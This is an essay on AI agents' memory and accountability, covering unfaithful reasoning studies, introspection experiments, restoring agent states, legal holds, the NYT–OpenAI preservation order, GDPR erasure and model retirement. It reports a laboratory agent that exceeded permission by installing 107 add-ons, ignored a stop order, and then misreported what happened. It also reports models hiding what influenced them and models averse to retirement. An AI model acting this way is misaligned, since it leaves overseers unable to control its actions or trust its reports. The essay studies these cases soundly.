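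Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded an article about the same tools for discussion. The agent argued for them. When he replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", the agent took it as permission. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 add-ons, overwritten the laboratory's register of its own add-ons, and tried to run a command that required administrator privileges. He noticed and told it to stop.

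The next day the agent reported to its reviewer that the installation had failed because a necessary program was missing. It asked for a better way to manage such programs and did not mention that nobody had approved the installation. When the head of the laboratory later questioned it in detail, it said that it had made a "catastrophic error" and that its reading of "continué" was "a classic case of motivated reasoning".

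The same model gave both accounts of the twelve minutes. Cuadros and Maiga treat the second account as a story shaped by the questions, and they establish what happened from logs, commands and files. They still think investigators should ask agents structured questions, because an agent's unprompted report may repeat the outlook that caused the trouble. Cuadros built and ran the system himself, which is another reason to prefer the logs.

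But the logs didn't help until somebody read them properly. The reviewing agent found and removed one unauthorised package after 18 hours, but nobody noticed the 107 add-ons or the damaged register until a full check three days after the incident.

### Whether models report what influenced them

Two incidents can't show how often agents misdescribe their own reasons. Experimenters can measure this because they introduce the influence on the model themselves, so they know what it is.

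In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

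Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 percent. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

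Records may not be enough to hold an agent accountable, because the written reasoning in the owner's transcript can leave out what influenced the agent. But the transcript is still much more informative than what the agent tells its user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4 percent of them, and acknowledged it nowhere in 11.8 percent. An owner who keeps only the emails his agent sent to customers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

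Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, came closer to questioning a witness, because they asked models to explain themselves afterwards. They requested 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which normally include Einstein more than 99 percent of the time. Then they inserted an instruction to leave Einstein out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Some versions included an absurd reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, and others a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Then they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

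| Model | Kept the item despite the absurd reason | Disclosed the absurd reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% |

The models usually gave respectable explanations instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The follow-up questions seem to include cases where the model had kept the item and so had nothing to disclose, which would make DeepSeek-R1 look somewhat less open than it was. The model also didn't write the inserted sentence, so failing to mention it isn't quite the same as lying about a decision. But the sentence did change the lists, and an investigator who believed the explanations would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

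An agent's readiness to confess is not much of a guide either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which of several answers came from a teenager, then were told the right answer and asked to explain their mistakes. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used words like "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, admitting for example that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth, yet the stereotype affected it more than any other model. Replit's agent may have been no more insightful when it spoke of catastrophic failure.

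### What models can detect inside themselves

Models have some access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, when the model was about to talk about a particular word, such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern representing dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

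With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The result depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept.

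In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It normally called the word an accident. If he had planted the pattern for bread in its activations before the reply, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. This is evidence that the model draws on its earlier states, rather than just guessing, when it reports whether an output was its own. But it also means that someone who can alter a model's activations can make it testify that it chose an act when it didn't.

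*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews findings that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they can identify it, and that injecting a pattern can simply make a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey checked for this bias with unrelated questions and found none in Opus 4.1. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the question of whether a model that passes the test is aware of its own state or merely sensitive to something irregular. It also mentions a model trained to detect injections, which caught 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised one model's sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, largely by having it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

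Investigators may eventually be able to check a model's report against the model's internal workings. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a test of whether a self-description comes from the process it describes, and tries it on 32 pairs of models. Until such tests are reliable, an agent's account of its motives is only a lead for investigators to follow up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

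People have a similar weakness. In experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people may be able to report what they were attending to even when they can't say why they decided as they did. If agents are similar, the shop's agent is more believable when it says it read the March note than when it says the note convinced it. The transcript already shows that the agent read the note, however, so the owner needs the agent's memory mainly to learn why it acted, which it is less reliable about.

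### What the agent's memory could still add

The first reason to keep the memory is that a record shows what an agent did more readily than why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models, reviews ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have innocent explanations. Suppose Tuesday's transcript shows that the agent never opened the man's order. It might have been careless, been deceived by the email, or thought the check unnecessary because of the March note. If the agent still has its context, it can answer questions about this that nobody thought to ask on Tuesday.

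An unreliable witness can still be useful if investigators can check what it says. METR's investigators had transcripts millions of words long. An agent that can tell investigators to look at the third search may save them days, and if that search shows nothing, they have lost only a few minutes. This is a good reason to question an agent before wiping it, but a weaker reason to leave its memory in place for years, since investigators can save its answers along with everything else.

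Real records also have gaps, so it is wrong to assume that the owner's copies are complete. Most of the transcripts that METR read were missing something. An agent's notes may fill such a gap, but questioning OpenAI's agents would not have recovered what a reset had cut from their transcripts, because the agents had lost it too. If a note does survive, a copy is as useful to an investigator as the one in the agent's own store.

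The remaining argument is that an agent whose memory is erased may repeat its mistake. If the owner tells it that an order number proves nothing and then wipes its memory, the agent may pay the next swindler.

The agent still needs the lesson, but the owner can give it the lesson without the memory. He can write a rule into its instructions or, better, have the bank refuse any refund that doesn't match an order. Remembering a correction may achieve little. The laboratory's agent acknowledged the order to stand down and went ahead anyway. It had apparently not forgotten the order, since its later account named it as one of two conflicting directives. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that the software around an agent should enforce important refusals.

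A memory of the whole episode might still teach the agent more than a rule would. An agent that can reread how the man built up his story might recognise the same trick when the next man quotes a delivery number instead. The owner can get this benefit by adding a summary of the case to the agent's notes. The summary would technically be a memory of the event, but one that the owner has written and checked.

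### Questioning a restored copy

Besides keeping an agent that remembers or a file that can't be questioned, the owner could save the agent's state on Friday, leave it switched off, and restore it if the insurer has questions. He would need the same version of the model, the full context including the agent's reasoning, the memory store, the settings, and a copy of whatever systems the agent was using.

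For an agent built on a language model, remembering differs little from keeping a complete transcript. The model computes its activations from the text in its context, so giving the same model the same text in the same form should restore its earlier state, apart from small numerical differences. Wiping the agent's memory is therefore reversible as long as somebody keeps the complete text and the model. A person who took a memory-erasing drug, by contrast, could watch their own video of an event and still not remember it.

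Those conditions often aren't met. Some developers withhold the full reasoning and retire old models. OpenAI cut off access to the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, even for its own researchers. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a posting of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments that removed one factor at a time.

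Such experiments are a better use of a restored agent than an interview. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a procedure for investigating an agent's failure at a task without asking the agent why it failed. An investigator chooses one step and specifies a different action for it. The software returns everything to its exact state just before that step, carries out the new action, shows the agent the result, and lets it continue alone. After several repetitions, the investigator's score is the fraction of runs in which the agent completes the task correctly.

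The owner could test the March note in a similar way, by restoring Tuesday's state 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, using a dummy bank account. Suppose the agent pays in 18 runs with the note and 3 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries, so the note clearly makes the agent much more likely to pay. The 3 payments also show that removing the note won't solve the whole problem. If the agent instead paid in only 1 of the 20 runs with the note, Tuesday's refund would look more like bad luck, since models choose their words partly at random.

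These runs show what makes this agent pay, but they can't prove what led it to pay on Tuesday. The restored copy can't simply tell him either. It has Tuesday's text and the same weights, so its account has more authority than any other model's would, but it has to compose that account now, in response to a new question. If he asks whether it was careless, it may apologize for carelessness just because the question suggested it.

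He also has to restore the right context. A discussion of *Why did my model do that*, a post about diagnosing models' behaviour, describes a hypothetical in which someone shows OpenAI's o3 a transcript from an entirely different model and tells o3 that the transcript is its own. If o3 then reasoned deceptively, an investigator would learn nothing about what o3 does in that situation. Pasting Tuesday's transcript into a message to Monday's agent is a milder form of the same mistake. In a case study, Hao and colleagues found that a model attributed a hint to the user when it appeared in the user's message, but adopted the hint as its own decision when it appeared in the model's own reasoning.

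Restored copies have a major advantage over a human witness because the owner can ask one copy a question, discard it, and ask the next question of a fresh copy that has not heard the first. The trainees who saw a misleading photograph after their interrogation could not return to their earlier memory. If ten copies give six different reasons for the refund, the owner knows not to rely on any of them. If all ten agree, they may still share a mistake, but he has ruled out the effect of his earlier questions.

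For some purposes, a restored copy answers as the agent that made the payment, because it has the same tendencies and can read everything that agent could read. But there can be ten such copies, none of which made the payment, and each is more like a very good reconstruction than a person returning to explain himself.

### Attributability, answerability and liability

An act can be attributed to an agent that doesn't remember it. The transcript and the bank's log show that the shop's agent made the payment on Tuesday, and clearing its notes on Friday doesn't change that. The record must identify everything that shaped the act: the version of the model, the owner's instructions, the note and the email. Blame may fall on different people depending on which of these was at fault. The developer has to explain the payment if the same model would have made it without the note under any sensible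 instructions. The owner has to explain it if the agent paid only because he had told it to keep customers happy no matter what.

Wiping an agent's memory can damage only one part of accountability, which is answerability. The owner can explain his own decisions from memory, but only the agent's past can show why it believed the man. The insurer could not learn this from a log of payments alone. A full transcript with the agent's reasoning would give a partial answer, since a model's stated reasoning often omits what influenced it. A state that investigators can restore and rerun would give a better one. The agent handling refunds on Monday does not need to remember Tuesday for any of this. If the owner wipes its memory and keeps no restorable state, he makes the refund harder to explain, and he should have to say why he wiped it.

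Whether the agent itself can be answerable is less certain. An agent can explain its act on request, and one whose memory has been restored can give an informed explanation. But answering for an act means giving one's actual reasons, and experiments so far show that models often give different ones. Leaving the memory in place would not solve this, because Replit's agent and the laboratory's agent both misdescribed events they could still recall.

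Liability depends least on the agent's memory, because the shop or its insurer bears the loss, just as Replit, not its agent, owed Lemkin his refund. Correction doesn't require memory either, and wiping a bad note may itself be the correction. Punishment is harder to assess, because it is unclear whether anything done to an agent counts as punishment. If something did, the test under the standard in Vernon Madison's case would be whether the agent could understand what it had done, and it could read the transcript to find out. Even Locke might accept a saved state, since he required only that someone could become conscious of the past act, but he would first want to know whether the agent is conscious at all.

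One might still want a sanction to deter other agents. A commenter on METR's report worried that by locking the model away, OpenAI was teaching future AIs not to get caught. If later models learn anything from its treatment, they will learn it from what people have written about the case, whether or not the model itself remembers the attack.

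## Keeping an agent's memory as evidence, and the claims against keeping it

An agent that answers a shop's email also sees what other people do. Suppose the shop sells a kettle that sometimes catches fire. In March, after eleven customers have complained, the owner adds an instruction to the agent's memory store to give them refunds and not mention the other fires. On 4 May, a customer in Ohio writes that her kettle has burned down her kitchen and injured her hand. The agent refunds her £40 and says nothing about the other complaints.

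Her lawyer will want the agent's memory because it shows what the owner knew in March, but the owner can delete it in a few seconds.

An agent's records may be better evidence about other people than about the agent itself. Models often misreport what influenced them, but an owner's instruction is recorded in his own words, so a lawyer who needs to show what he said only needs a copy. If the note were instead the agent's summary of what he said, she would have to consider whether the summary was accurate.

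Developers can have the same conflict of interest as the shop's owner. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held the transcripts and chose which ones METR's investigators saw, although the transcripts were also evidence about OpenAI's own safeguards.

### Legal holds and lost evidence

American law requires people to preserve relevant records once a lawsuit is foreseeable, a duty called a legal hold. For the owner, it probably begins on 4 May, when he receives an email about an injury, and not weeks later when a lawyer writes to him. If his software clears old transcripts every 30 days, he has to stop it from clearing the relevant ones.

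Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal court can do if he loses electronic evidence. The judge first asks three questions:

1. Should he have preserved the information because he could foresee the lawsuit?
2. Did he lose it because he failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore it or get it from somewhere else?

If any answer is no, the rule provides no sanction. If all three are yes, the judge may repair any damage to the customer's case, for example by letting her tell the jury about the missing note. The judge can presume that the note was bad for the owner, or even decide the case in the customer's favour, only if the owner meant to deprive her of it.

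Before December 2015, some federal courts imposed harsh sanctions for negligently losing evidence. Allman (2020) finds that requiring intent has made a difference. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), the chair of the subcommittee that drafted the rule said it should encourage reasonable steps to preserve evidence, cure any harm from its loss and deter deliberate loss.

The third question matters a great deal for agents because their records often exist in several places. If the owner wipes the memory store but the developer still has a transcript showing the instruction, the customer can get the transcript and the court has no need to punish the owner. The requirement of intent helps the customer less, because an owner who sets his software to delete everything after a week can say he did it to save money, and she will find it hard to prove otherwise.

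### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The best-known dispute about preserving AI records began when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users. They could learn this from OpenAI's output logs, but the company was deleting some of them, often at users' request.

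In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI had still not said it would do so without a court order, so on 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). This included data that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

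According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers. OpenAI objected that it had promised users that it would remove deleted chats within 30 days, and that the publishers were only speculating that these chats would help them.

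Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. This is a good reason to look at deleted chats, because if people tend to delete the incriminating ones, the remaining chats will be misleading. But people also delete chats about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and nobody knew how many deletions were of each kind.

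A random sample of the deleted chats might have been enough. Estimating a share of about 1 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 38,000 conversations, even if there are billions. Finding rarer events requires far more. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of a million, a sample of 38,000 would probably include no examples, while a sample of 20 million would include about 20.

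The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data on 26 September, after a little over four months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. The parties' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

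The publishers also sought logs that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce millions of logs, and the district court upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026). Wang found that the logs were relevant, and that anonymising them and restricting access would reduce the harm to users' privacy. In March she told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

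Wang refused OpenAI's request for the Times's own AI logs because they had little to do with the central issue and the cost of reviewing them was out of proportion to their value. The Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which she estimated would take over 1,300 hours and could cost more than $1 million.

Each side has accused the other of destroying evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). It denies destroying any data and says that the Times secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. By early November the judge had not yet decided the main question,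 whether OpenAI could lawfully use the articles (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Records that nobody made

A legal hold can preserve only records that have been stored. If the kettle shop's owner had chosen zero data retention before the first complaint, his developer would have no transcripts to give the customer's lawyer.

On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors assessing how well companies control their AI systems. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct*, reports that prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told a system to do and what it did. They should also ask whether zero data retention was a reasonable choice given the risks, and whether independent staff could reconstruct an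 agent's actions across several companies' systems. The guidance gives businesses a reason to keep records, but a limited one, because it creates no new legal duty and the Ohio customer can't enforce it.

Government agencies can also avoid leaving a record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer counts as one depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in making a decision. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their use of AI in effect shield their decisions from oversight.

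By the end of 2026, courts had begun to ask for such records in other cases. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that one judge ordered an expert witness to disclose the AI prompts her team had used to choose which documents she read, but nobody had kept a complete set. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that another judge ordered the music company Udio to give Sony a sample of users' prompts and the songs its system made in response. The two companies had hired a neutral statistician to help choose the sample.

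These disputes concerned prompts and outputs, not notes that an agent keeps for its own later use. But Susskind observes that courts treat AI data like any other electronic record, so the same rules should cover a memory store. She advises lawyers to mention AI data explicitly when they tell clients what to preserve. Otherwise, the shop's owner might save his emails but overlook the agent's notes.

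### Privacy, erasure and security

One of the eleven earlier customers lives in Lyon. She complained about her kettle, and in other messages told the agent about her divorce and asked for a delivery to her new address. She now wants the shop to delete everything it has about her.

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The right applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it was collected for, or when someone withdraws the consent the organisation relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It may refuse to erase data that it needs to bring or defend legal claims, or that European or national law requires it to keep. Even if nobody complains, Article 5 allows organisations to keep data that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires.

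The owner can therefore keep her complaint about the kettle while the Ohio lawsuit is likely, but he should delete the messages about her divorce from the memory store and the saved transcripts as well as from his inbox. An American court order is harder to fit into these rules because it isn't an obligation under European law. An organisation that obeys one has to justify keeping the data on another ground, such as the exception for legal claims. The agreement that ended the ChatGPT order released European chats, which eased this conflict but didn't resolve it.

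The customer in Lyon may also worry about who will read her messages. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose private conversations with chatbots became public in court. People who fear this may withhold even information that an agent needs to help them.

In a lawsuit, an agent can also hold the other side's secrets. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, Alan Tillman, defending himself in a trademark case, gave an AI agent on his computer access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that on 2 December a judge found he had broken a court order. The order required him to certify in writing beforehand that there were safeguards for deletion,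 access and security. A litigant may therefore have to preserve some of what an agent has read and make sure the rest can be deleted.

The longer an organisation keeps files, the more time a thief has to steal them. If the chance of a break-in is 2 percent a year, it is about 4 percent over two years and 18 percent over ten. Agents' transcripts tempt thieves because they can include passwords as well as personal details. An old note in the live memory store poses a different danger, because if a swindler planted it, the agent may keep acting on it. The owner can deal with that by moving the note out of the store and into a sealed copy.

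### Retired models and their interviews

Nobody knows whether agents have welfare, but if they do, they may have claims of their own about what people keep or delete. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) takes this possibility seriously. The company promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it does not promise to act on them.

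Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", and the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic also kept it available to paying users, but hasn't promised to do this for other models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a retired model usually stops answering requests.

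Preserving the weights could help the Ohio customer, though the weights alone would not reveal what the owner wrote in March. Someone with the weights and the shop's saved records could restore the agent and test whether it would have warned her without his instruction. But Anthropic's promise to keep the weights is voluntary and lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic closed, outsiders might lose the weights just when they most wanted to investigate it.

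A retirement interview would help her much less. The model's weights did not change while it worked for the shop, so it would have no information about the kettles unless the interviewers gave it the shop's records. Anthropic told Opus 3 about its deployment and users' reactions before asking for its thoughts. On those subjects the model had only secondhand information, as Franz Werfel did about the Armenian massacre.

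The interview is first-hand evidence of how the model answers particular questions in one setting, including what it says it would prefer. That could be useful to later researchers who want to compare models or judge how a company treated them. The interview is poor evidence of wrongdoing by the company, because the company trained the model, chooses the questions and conducts the interview. Anthropic itself says that the context, the model's level of trust in the company, and whether the model believes the interview is genuine can bias the answers.

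Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models, especially older Claude models, are so averse to retirement that retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models object less, but she suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. That is possible, but developers might also have trained them to be calmer about retirement, and the models' answers cannot show which explanation is right. If calm and distressed answers both count as evidence of harm, it is hard to see what answer could count as evidence against harm.

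Her complaint is about ending a model's use, not about deleting one agent's notes. If the agent cares about its memories, deleting the only copy might wrong it, and keeping a sealed copy would make the deletion reversible. Keeping the copy probably wouldn't hurt the agent, since a file that isn't running presumably feels nothing. Restoring the agent fifty times to question it about a house fire might. Investigators who take its welfare seriously could therefore keep the file and limit how often they run it.

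### Which human arguments transfer

The argument for asking the old woman to speak before she forgot was that nobody else had been on the train. An agent's memory can also be the only record of something. The owner typed his instruction straight into the store, so there may be no email or phone record of it. Almost the same argument therefore applies to the agent, but it is only a reason to keep the information, so the agent can forget once someone has made a reliable copy.

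The Council's worry about mass numbing, a harm that arises only when many people make the same choice, is more realistic for agents than it was for survivors. One shop that deletes its transcripts every month does the public little harm. If every shop using the same model does so, nobody may discover that the model regularly leaves out safety warnings. Survivors would decide one by one, whereas a software company can change the default setting for thousands of shops at once. But the remedy is also easier, because a random sample of transcripts with the names removed would reveal a common fault without anyone having to keep them all.

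The objection that remembering unfairly burdens the person who remembers applies differently to an agent. The old woman had nightmares, but there is no comparable evidence that a stored file makes an agent suffer. The burden falls instead on the people in the file, such as the customer in Lyon, who never volunteered to have her divorce preserved for a stranger's lawsuit. Her burden is a reason to keep less about her, but it doesn't excuse the owner from keeping the evidence, since he mainly has to pay for storage and risk losing a case he deserves to lose.

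The argument from respect for victims applies only partly to an agent's memory. A town honours its dead by reading their names, but keeping photographs of the Ohio customer's burned hand on a server does not honour her. She may want them deleted as soon as the case is over. But she can reasonably demand that the owner not destroy the evidence of how she was hurt, since that would wrong her a second time.

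### A retention rule for the kettle fire

The shop's software should copy the evidence automatically whenever a customer reports an injury, so that the owner does not decide whether the fire is serious enough to require a copy. On 4 May it would save the memory store, the record of who wrote each note, every transcript about the kettle, the agent's settings and the version of the model. If the developer plans to retire that version, the two sides should agree on any tests they want and run them before it does.

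The software then encrypts the copy and gives the encrypted file to the owner, the customer and an independent records firm. It splits the key so that any two of them can open the file but none can do so alone. In a simplified example, the key is 7 and the software picks the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the owner the point (1, 10), the customer (2, 13) and the firm (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and the key is the value where it crosses the vertical axis. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

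If the owner destroys his share, the customer and the firm can still open the file. The firm should agree to use its share only with both sides' consent or a court order, so that the customer can't browse other people's complaints.

| What to keep | Who holds it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store, kettle transcripts, settings and test results | All three, in the encrypted file | When the case and any appeal are over, or after 27 months if she never sues |
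| Names of the eleven earlier customers | All three, in a separate encrypted file | When both sides agree that they need none of them as witnesses, or with the main file if that is sooner |
| Unrelated messages, such as those about the divorce | Nobody, once the owner has checked that they are irrelevant | Within a month of a valid request, or on the shop's normal schedule |
| A short account of the incident without names | The owner and the records firm | When the shop no longer sells kettles or uses the agent |

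The 27 months are the two years Ohio law generally gives people to sue over injuries from a defective product, plus three months in case she files on the last day and the papers take time to arrive. The firm should check every six months whether anyone still needs the file. If a regulator opens an investigation in the meantime, the firm should also keep the file until the investigation ends.

The owner should remove the March instruction from the live agent as soon as the encrypted copies are safe, because the next customer needs to hear about the fires. When the file is due to be deleted, at least two of the three holders destroy their shares of the key, which makes every remaining encrypted copy unreadable. They also delete the copies and any decrypted versions, and the firm records the date and who agreed.
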